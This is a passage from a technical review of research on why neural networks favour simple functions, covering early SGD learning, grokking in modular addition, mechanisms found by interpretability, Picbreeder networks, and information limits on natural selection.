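Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early progress a linear classifier can explain. A linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold. They trained networks on two-way choices, such as whether a CIFAR-10 image shows an animal or an object, using plain SGD without weight decay. Write I(F; Y) for the number of bits of information that the network's answer F gives about the correct label Y. Write I(F; Y | L) for the information it still gives someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer L. The linear classifier then explains this share of the network's success:

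(I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)) / I(F; Y)

The share is 1 if the network's answer adds no information about the label to the linear classifier's. On a task that divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five, the share was 0.80 when the network had just caught up with the linear classifier. Any two classifiers that are usually right will often agree, so Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing the linear classifier with a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. The share was then only 0.31.

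They then continued training until the networks fitted all the training examples. The linear classifier still explained roughly the same amount of the networks' success, so the networks kept what they had learned early and added nonlinear improvements to it. However, the measure only compares answers on typical data, so the boundary between a network's two answers may be complicated even early in training.

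Early learning also relies on coarse properties of the data. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) made simplified copies of the CIFAR-10 training images. The crudest copy preserved only each category's average image and the covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of pixel values vary together. They trained an 18-layer network on each copy from the same starting weights and tested it on real images. For about 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest copy did as well as one trained on real images. Networks trained on copies from two image generators, which also reproduce more intricate patterns, matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

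A network can learn to use more intricate patterns in its data without computing a more complicated function. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, whose decision boundary is always flat. During training, the boundary turned first to a position that depended on the average of each class, then to one that also depended on the covariances, and then towards the best position, which depends on finer details. The neuron computed the same simple kind of function throughout. This differs from the theoretical sequence in which a network gains effective units one at a time.

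These experiments show no sign that complexity stops rising while a more complex function would still fit the data better. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated this by training a network to classify points in a disc. A wavy curve separated the two classes, and 10% of the points had the wrong label. The network's boundary was almost straight at first, then became wavier, and finally bent around mislabelled points. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar result that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin obtained for linear models in 2021. The fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. If deep networks work the same way, the function they learn can become very complicated overall while its predictions on new data still come mostly from the simple part.

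### Simple features beside complex ones

Training might still fail to produce useful complexity when a simple solution is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with data in which many features predict the label equally well. One feature is linear, with positive examples at one end of a scale and negative examples at the other, so a single cut separates them. The others are slab features, in which the classes alternate in bands. A five-slab feature has five bands, so separating the classes takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues measured complexity by the number of linear pieces a boundary needs, and they fixed this measure before training.

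To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled some features' values among the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slabs at once did not change its accuracy, even with 249 slabs and only one linear feature. The networks could learn the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear feature was missing. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature rather than the slabs.

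A version with images gave the same result. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The trained networks used only the linear feature, although a boundary that uses all d features can have a margin about √d times as large, or about 16 times as large with 250 features. The maximum-margin theorem for linear models might lead one to expect the larger margin. Because the networks' margin was smaller, small changes to the linear feature were enough to make them misclassify inputs. Shah and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent gives nearly all its weight to the linear feature when the data have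 one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many irrelevant inputs.

The preference for the linear feature persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another test, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a network that relied on it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The seven-slab features were perfectly reliable. Networks still relied on the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have learned functions more complicated than a single cut to fit many of the examples where the linear feature was uninformative, but this extra complexity did not help them on new data.

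Marty and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks abandon an unreliable clue when they have enough data. The two-part code could reconcile these results. The ambiguous examples leave an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits per label, so a slab rule that takes 10,000 extra bits to describe shortens the total code only after 100,000 examples. Shah's networks had enough data to learn the slabs, but perhaps too little for the slab rule to shorten the code.

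Natural images may also produce a weaker preference than these tests suggest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Networks with random weights

Some of the preference for simple functions exists before training begins. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, set a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can express almost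 all of them. If every function were equally likely, ten billion random settings of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

In fact, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the function in position r, when ranked by frequency, was close to

1 / (88.7 r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the commonest function has a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds all the way down the ranking, which nobody could check by sampling, the rarest functions are more than 10³⁸ times less likely.

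All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how much a standard method of file compression can shorten the list of answers. Common functions also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that were less sensitive to changes in the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a general bound on the probability that a random setting produces an output x,

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

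where K(x) approximates the output's Kolmogorov complexity and the constants a and b depend on the system. The same bound describes how random RNA sequences fold into shapes. It prevents complex outputs from being common but allows simple outputs to be rare.

Parity is one of these rare simple functions. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) analysed how many input bits must change before the answer of a very wide ReLU network with random weights changes. For 1,000 input bits, their results imply the following averages.

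| Function of 1,000 bits | Fewest flips that change the answer | Random flips until the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random deep ReLU network | 4.8 or more | about 330 |
| Function picked at random from all possible functions | 1 | 2 |
| Parity of all the bits | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 330 comes from simulations, but De Palma and colleagues proved that the number grows in proportion to the length of the input. The probability that a random network computes parity shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. Random ReLU networks therefore tend to compute functions that change slowly across the inputs, and a function with a short program can still be rare.

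In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues tested how much SGD adds to this bias. They estimated how often SGD arrives at each function after fitting a training set perfectly, and compared this with the probability that a random network computes the function, given that it fits the same training set. The two probabilities correlated well, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias, although they also found smaller effects that depend on the optimiser.

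### Training by guesswork

Guess and check is a way to train a network without gradient descent. The researcher draws random weights until the network fits the training data. If a random network fits with a probability of one in a million, this takes about a million guesses, so the method is practical only for small problems.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by guess and check did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues write in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in this comparison. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, gradient descent did better, especially in wide networks. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues reproduced Chiang's result with a different loss, but not when they replaced the ordinary network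 with an architecture they call an "unbiased learner".

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check is worse than gradient descent in some cases of matrix factorisation with a low-rank target. With a linear, tanh or sine activation, widening the factors makes guess and check worse, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. But with linear activations and suitably normalised random weights, guess and check approaches perfect reconstruction as the depth (the number of factors) increases. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

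Random matrix theory suggests why width and depth have opposite effects. In a wide two-layer linear factorisation, each entry of the table is a sum of many random products, and the entries are nearly independent. A guess that matches the known entries therefore gives almost no information about the rest. Multiplying many random matrices, however, tends to produce a table close to rank one. For two-by-two matrices with normally distributed entries, each additional factor typically doubles the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller, so ten factors give a ratio of roughly 1,000. If the factors are 100 units wide, the ratio between the two largest singular values grows by only about 0.5% per factor, so reaching 1,000 takes over 1,300 factors.

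Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random choice can work well in ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D, and choose its weights uniformly from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n examples. They assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d would also explain the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the probability of an error on a new input is then at most about

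w d W D / n

For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about 10 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can explain the data, the numerator of the fraction is only 300,000. The smaller network can fit inside the larger one in an enormous number of ways. With enough data, the weight settings that reproduce the smaller network take up far more of the space of weights than settings that fit the examples but fail on other inputs.

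This bound also grows with W. If the width increases while the number of examples stays the same, the bound eventually guarantees nothing, which is consistent with guess and check failing in wide factorisations. Choosing a network at random from a suitable architecture can therefore be enough when data are plentiful, but gradient descent can add a useful bias of its own. Das and colleagues found with ResNet-9 that the starting weights also matter.

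### Changing the activation function

If the architecture is an important source of the preference, changing it should change the functions that networks favour. In De Palma and colleagues' analysis, the average number of flips to the nearest input of n bits with a different answer is

√(n / (2π F′ ln n))

where F′ measures how quickly the outputs for two similar inputs drift apart. For ReLU networks F′ is at most 1, but for tanh networks with certain scales of starting weights it grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 1,000 input bits, raising F′ from 1 to 23 reduces the average from 4.8 flips to one, the same as for a function picked at random. If F′ doubled with each layer, five layers would be enough.

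In 2024, Teney and colleagues showed that networks' preference for simple functions can be weakened or strengthened by the choice of activation function and by the weights in the layers that rescale a network's internal signals. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues deliberately weakened the preference by changing the scale of the starting weights. They argued from the results that networks succeed on new data partly because they are biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

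Teney and colleagues followed this up in *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* (2025), where they used training to find new activation functions for particular tasks. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group concluded that ReLU networks are nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Activation functions that favour more complex functions worked better for those tasks.

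In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) ran similar tests on CLIP models, which match images with text and are much larger than the networks in most of these studies. They varied the smoothness of the activation functions in some models and the scale of the normalisation weights in others. Their results also show that the choice of complexity measure matters a great deal. A common measure adds up the changes in a model's output along a path from one image to another. For one model, this measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 however much they smoothed the activation functions.

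Chang and colleagues point out that this measure can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, the line 10x changes by 10 between x = 0 and x = 1. A wave that completes five cycles between 0.1 and −0.1 over the same interval changes by a total of only 2, although it is more complex. They therefore divided a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoothing the activations raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

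Models with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while more complex models did better on images that an attacker had altered to fool them specifically.

### The objection to Occam's razor

A popular explanation of why neural networks do well on new data is that they prefer simple functions and that simple functions are more likely to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the second claim lacks justification. Classical learning theory proves that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data when the learner chooses from a class of models with limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. The individual models in the class do not have to be simple. Suppose a learner must choose among a thousand random tables, each with a million entries, and one of them is correct. About 20 random examples will normally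 be enough to identify the correct table. Conversely, functions of the form sin(αx) have very short formulas, but together they have unlimited capacity.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. Whether an individual model counts as simple also depends on the measure of simplicity, as the example of parity showed. They think a substantial assumption about which models are good looks like an established principle because it is called "simplicity".

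This objection does not undermine the evidence that networks have the preference, which depends only on choosing a measure and applying it consistently. It concerns whether the preference explains their success. The best reply avoids the word "simple" and uses a probability that researchers can estimate. Let P be the probability that a random network fits all m training examples, and suppose we pick a network at random from those that fit. According to a theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply, its expected error ε on new data satisfies

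−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and let δ be 0.01. If P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but far larger than the average for arbitrary labels, the expected error is at most 6.8%. If the labels are random, P averages 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the examples and their probabilities add up to 1. The limit then rises to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The same architecture therefore comes with a useful guarantee on one dataset and none on the other, and the calculation does not require anyone to choose a language for describing functions.

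The theorem covers SGD only to the extent that SGD chooses among the networks that fit the data as random sampling would. Sterkenburg and colleagues also answer such replies by noting that these bounds are tight only when the data suit the architecture's built-in probabilities, so we still need to explain why natural data do. They consider whether the world itself is simple, whether people collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns, and whether particular domains have their own kinds of structure. The last possibility fits the experiments best, since ReLU networks seem to suit images better than tabular data. The reply shows how a preference can lead to good predictions on suitable data, but it does not show that simpler functions are more likely to be right in general.

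### Simple functions and their mechanisms

According to these studies, much of the bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture, including the activation function, and from the scale of the starting weights. Gradient descent can strengthen or change this bias. But experiments that examine only a network's inputs and outputs cannot show that its mechanisms are simple.

The seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied has 2,001 adjustable weights and thresholds. If a random setting of them gives the same answer to all 128 possible inputs, the function is very simple, but the mechanism still passes signals through two layers of 40 units with arbitrary weights. Almost no such set of weights has a short description. This mismatch is typical of random sampling, because a function is common among random networks when many settings compute it, and most of those settings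 have no simple structure.

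## Experiments that examine the mechanisms inside small networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether training produced a simple mechanism, which is easiest when the network is small and its task has exact answers. They have most closely studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the hand passes the top once and 113 is subtracted from 150. The addition table for this clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

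In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table, about 3,830 entries, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training entry right but did badly on the test entries. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test entries rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

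The network had enough room to store the whole table without finding the rule. Storing the table as a list of arbitrary entries would take about 87,000 bits. The network had about 227,000 weights, enough to store five copies at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in language models.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It first places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the attention and middle layers do by multiplying coordinates:

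cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer gives each possible answer c a score by rotating back through the angle wc:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1, because w(a + b − c) is then a whole number of turns, and every other answer scores lower. But with a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.9985, so a tiny error in the weights could change the result. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

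| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Best score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.9985 |
| The network's five | 5 | 2.59 |
| All 56 that differ | 56 | −0.5 |

A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others, so the gap widens as frequencies are added.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. The last layer uses ten directions in the middle layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a single frequency accounted for most of the unit's activity.

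This mechanism is far more regular than a lookup table, but it is more elaborate than the function requires. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. Even the rotation method needs only one frequency in exact arithmetic, but the network uses five, with dozens of units for each.

### How the memorised answers disappear

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They calculated the loss using only the five key frequencies to measure how well the rotation mechanism worked by itself, and the loss on the training data without those frequencies to measure how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

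For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training entries and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the rotation mechanism and came to depend on it for the training entries too, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the remaining memorised answers disappeared, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process, as with the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found on parity.

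Weight decay seems to cause the removal. With the settings used here, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per pass unless the gradient of the loss counteracts this. A weight that no longer helps reduce the loss therefore falls to 1% of its size in about 4,600 passes, the length of the last phase. Weight decay removed the cancelling signals from the two-weight network in the same way. These networks took longer to grok when weight decay was weaker, and they did not grok at all without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

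### When a rule costs less than a table

Weight decay shrinks every weight, yet the rule survives and the memorised answers do not. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to efficiency, meaning the strength of the output that a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Even after the network gets every training example right, stronger outputs for the right answers still lower the loss, but the weights that produce them add to the weight decay penalty. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces a stronger output for the same weight norm.

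A circuit that applies the rule can handle another training example without changing, whereas a memorising circuit needs extra weight to store it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which applying the rule becomes more efficient than memorising. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises, since otherwise there would be no delay before it generalises.

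Experiments on addition modulo 113 tested the prediction. Some networks were trained on random answers, so they could only memorise. Others were trained on large datasets and relied almost entirely on the rule, with over 95% of their output coming from the rotation mechanism. For the same strength of output, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the rule needed the same weights throughout. However, efficiency varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the rule.

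The theory also led Varma and colleagues to an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. They trained networks on the full table until the networks had learned the rule perfectly, then continued training them on a small part of the table. When that part had fewer than a certain number of entries, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero. Nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the rule, but the networks lost it because memorising a few entries required smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call this effect ungrokking. As the theory predicted, it happened at nearly the same dataset size for all the strengths of weight decay they tried.

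Near the critical dataset size, a network may keep both mechanisms. In at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples (12% to 16% of the table), accuracy on the test entries rose late and ended at a partial level, such as 83%.

These results are good evidence that training with weight decay favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights, and that it does so reliably only with enough data. The trade-off resembles the one in the two-part code, with weight norm in place of bits. But the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that implicit regularisation has a similar but weaker effect. They also point out that weight norm is only one constraint on a network, whose circuits may also interfere with one another or compete for limited space.

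### Several mechanisms for the same table

Training does not always produce the same rule. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that changes in the training set-up could lead networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. They named the mechanism described above the Clock, and another one the Pizza. Instead of multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, the Pizza adds them, which gives

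cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and a matching formula for the sines. The result is twice the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on a + b, so the network can read the answer from it. The disadvantage is that the midpoint lies close to the centre when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The signal is then weak, and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

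The number of frequencies also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda's transformers used three to eight, while ordinary networks with one hidden layer used every distinct frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. It also cites a proof that a trigonometric solution of this kind maximises the margin. The calculation for one, five and 56 frequencies suggests that extra frequencies can help because they widen the gap between right and wrong answers, even relative to the total score. A preference for wide margins may therefore favour a mechanism with more parts.

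A mechanism can seem more complex than it is because of how researchers describe it. Networks can also learn multiplication modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses found that they used every frequency, which made their mechanism look much less orderly than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from using frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its logarithm. For example, modulo 7, the number 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1. With frequencies that suit these logarithms, the network's mechanism uses only a few, and its units fall into clear groups.

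### Complexity during training

Measured complexity can fall as well as rise during training. In 2024, DeMoss and colleagues estimated a network's complexity from how far its weights could be compressed. They found that complexity rose while the network memorised the training data and fell when it later generalised, a transition known as grokking. Also in 2024, Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of small transformers into stages using estimates of the learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights.

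Results on other measures are similar. In Nanda's network, the sum of squared weights fell and the weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies as the memorised answers disappeared. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2026 showing that the number of dimensions a hidden layer's activity effectively uses drops sharply at or just before the start of grokking, especially in the deepest hidden layer.

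The temporary complexity may sometimes be useful, since finding the relevant bits of a parity can take a much wider network than computing it. Singh and colleagues put a figure on this using a network's effective width, roughly the number of independent patterns among its units' responses. For the parity of k bits out of D, the effective width R that a network needs at the start of training in order to detect the right bits from N examples is given by

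N × R ≈ Dᵏ⁻¹

leaving out constants and logarithms. For three relevant bits out of 50, the right-hand side is 2,500, so an effective width of 5 would go with 500 examples and a width of 25 with 100. The analysis covers an idealised learner that gets noisy gradients, and it does not prove that training later discards the extra parts.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

Weight decay removed the memorised answers in modular addition, but a network can also develop a disorderly mechanism and keep it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same output but developed in very different ways. Some of them came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Visitors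 saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks to produce the next 15, occasionally adding new units and connections.

One line of descent led to a network that generates a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used SGD to train it to match the original's colour at every pixel, which produced a skull that looks the same.

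Because the input is a position in the picture, each hidden unit's response can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures show left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and only 24 of them are distinct. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the skull meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences with two other Picbreeder pictures, and trained networks with ReLU units were also disorderly.

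They describe the trained mechanism as fractured, because it produces the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the evolved mechanism unified and factored. Being unified and factored is not quite the same as having a short description because, as they point out, the most compressed network for drawing one skull need not have a separate control for the mouth.

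The experiment shows that two networks with the same outputs can differ greatly in how orderly they are inside. It is much weaker evidence about gradient descent and evolution in general, because the two procedures differed in several other ways. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and could choose whichever images they found interesting. People tend to like symmetry, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull. The evolved networks also started small and grew, while SGD trained a full-sized network from the start to reproduce a finished picture.

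Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not blame SGD alone. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and SGD.

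The sample is also small, with three pictures chosen from the thousands that visitors discovered. The later paper *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) does not fully solve this problem, because it also takes its orderly networks from Picbreeder.

### Changing the wiring or the objective

If architecture partly explains why gradient descent produces disorderly mechanisms, training a network with different wiring should produce more orderly ones. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the specialised wiring of an evolved Picbreeder network but gave its other connections random weights. When they trained it with Adam, many of its units developed symmetrical patterns, although the trained network was less orderly than the evolved one.

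They then tried to find such wiring without using evolution. They trained a dense network, removed units that closely resembled another unit in the same layer, retrained the rest, and repeated these steps. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. About 94% of the weights were therefore unnecessary, although ordinary training had kept them.

Which connections were removed mattered more than how many. To measure how orderly a network was, Do and colleagues changed its weights one at a time and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the resulting picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods failed this test for every weight, while those pruned by similarity passed it for some. The orderliness score also peaked at a particular depth for each picture, and adding or removing layers lowered it.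 Because the score depends on the image-reading model's output, it is better for comparing networks than as an absolute measure.

Sheppard and colleagues changed the objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the first and then reconstruct it. In one version, it compressed each hidden unit's responses to all the inputs into two numbers. They penalized the first network for reconstruction errors as well as for errors on its task, which favored regular patterns that are easy to compress. They also scaled each unit's activity to a standard size, so the first network could not avoid the penalty just by making its activity weaker.

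A network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed irregular patterns without the penalty, as in Kumar's experiment, and visibly more regular ones with it. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with both weight decay and the penalty grokked in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone, in the median of eight runs. This count leaves out the work of training the second network. Gradient descent can therefore reach more orderly mechanisms when the objective rewards them. The disorder in Kumar's trained networks probably comes at least partly from the lack of such a reward, rather than from a fixed limit on what gradient descent can find.

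In 2025, Gao and colleagues constrained small language models more directly by training transformers with most of their weights forced to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could still perform certain simple tasks. These circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, which suggests that ordinary training uses more connections for a task than the task needs. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Some of the extra connections in ordinary models may let many mechanisms share the same units, so a connection that is unnecessary for one task may still be useful elsewhere in the network.

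### When redundant parts survive

Even with weight decay, a less efficient mechanism may not disappear completely. Varma and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which a rule and a memorised table both contribute to the right answer. Suppose the table needs weights twice as large as the rule's to produce the same output, so its penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is four times as large. If the output is proportional to the weights, as in a single layer, the penalty is proportional to the square of the output. Producing a total output of 1 with the rule alone gives a penalty of 1. Taking 0.8 from the rule and 0.2 from the table gives a penalty of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8, so the solution with the lowest penalty keeps some of the table.

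With two layers, the weights in both can grow together, so doubling the output only doubles the sum of squares. The same mixture of rule and table now has a sum of squares of 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6, while the rule alone still has 1, so the best solution has no table. Varma and colleagues prove that the best solution in their model can be either a mixture or the rule alone, depending on how steeply the output grows with the weights.

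Redundant steps can also remain in a mechanism that works almost perfectly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small transformers to add five-, six- or ten-digit numbers. Carrying is the hard part because the models write the answer from left to right, and the first digit of a sum such as 55555 + 44445 depends on the last pair of digits. All seven of their two-layer addition models used the same method. They sorted the pairs of digits into those that always produce a carry, those that add up to 9 and so produce a carry only if they receive one, and those that never produce a carry, then combined the results across the number. Some models also separately calculated whether each pair produces a carry by itself, although the sorting had already determined this.

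Other parts that look excessive are needed for rare cases. An earlier one-layer addition model used 21 nodes (a node is one attention head or one processing layer at one position in the text) and was right about 99% of the time. A two-layer model used 36 nodes and was right 99.9999% of the time. It needed the extra nodes for long chains of carries. Carries that run through all five digits occur only a few times in 100,000 random sums, and Quirke and colleagues added more of these cases to the training data. A researcher who tested the models only on random sums could easily have mistaken the extra nodes for redundant ones.

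These experiments give detailed examples of training removing or keeping unnecessary parts, but they are a poor guide to how often each happens in large models. Modular addition has an exact rule, and applying it is clearly different from memorising the table. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation of the sudden switch from memorising to applying the rule depends on there being no intermediate circuits. In language, useful mechanisms probably range from broad rules to single exceptions, and they differ in efficiency and in how quickly a network learns them. Nanda's network was also trained on the same examples thousands of times under strong weight decay, which made its first solution unusually likely to be replaced.

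Small tasks are even less informative about an upper limit on complexity. The rotation mechanism needs only a fraction of the network's capacity, and once the network has learned it, more complexity could hardly improve its answers. The experiments can therefore show that complexity stops growing when a task is solved, but not whether it would stop on a task where there is always more to learn.

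## How much information natural selection can store in a genome

A network has nothing more to learn about modular addition once it has learned the rule, but natural selection has worked for almost four billion years on a task with no final answer. Information might still limit the complexity of what selection produces, because births and deaths supply a limited amount of it, as labels and rewards do when a network is trained.

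DNA has four bases, so specifying one takes two bits. If selection fixes particular bases at n sites where chance would have left any of the four, it has added 2n bits of information to the genome. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), but this is an upper limit on the information from selection, which includes only what would be repeated if evolution ran again under the same conditions. Many of the genome's bases are there by chance and would probably be different in a second run.

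Natural selection can face two separate limits, one on how fast a population gains information and the other on how much it can keep despite continual copying errors.

### The early limits

Suppose one individual in 16 carries a useful variant, and selection spreads it to the whole population. This adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information to the genome. If every carrier survives and half the population dies in each generation, the carriers' share doubles each time, so the spread takes four generations and adds one bit in each.

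Kimura (1961) generalized this reasoning in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. He showed that information accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces an older one. His estimate of the load, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that, at the standard rate of evolution, higher animals have gained on the order of 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

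In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, Worden restates a similar limit. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. Worden counts only information that shows in the organism's form or behaviour. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown, and halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. The limit applies to all traits combined, so any single part of the body typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

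Worden applies this to the brain. Animals with brains have lived through roughly 100 million generations, so if selection added a tenth of a bit to the brain's design in each, that design contains at most about 10 million bits. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about two million years, or some 80,000 generations of 25 years. Even a full bit per generation would have added less than 1% to the design in that time, so Worden thinks language must rely mostly on abilities that other primates already had.

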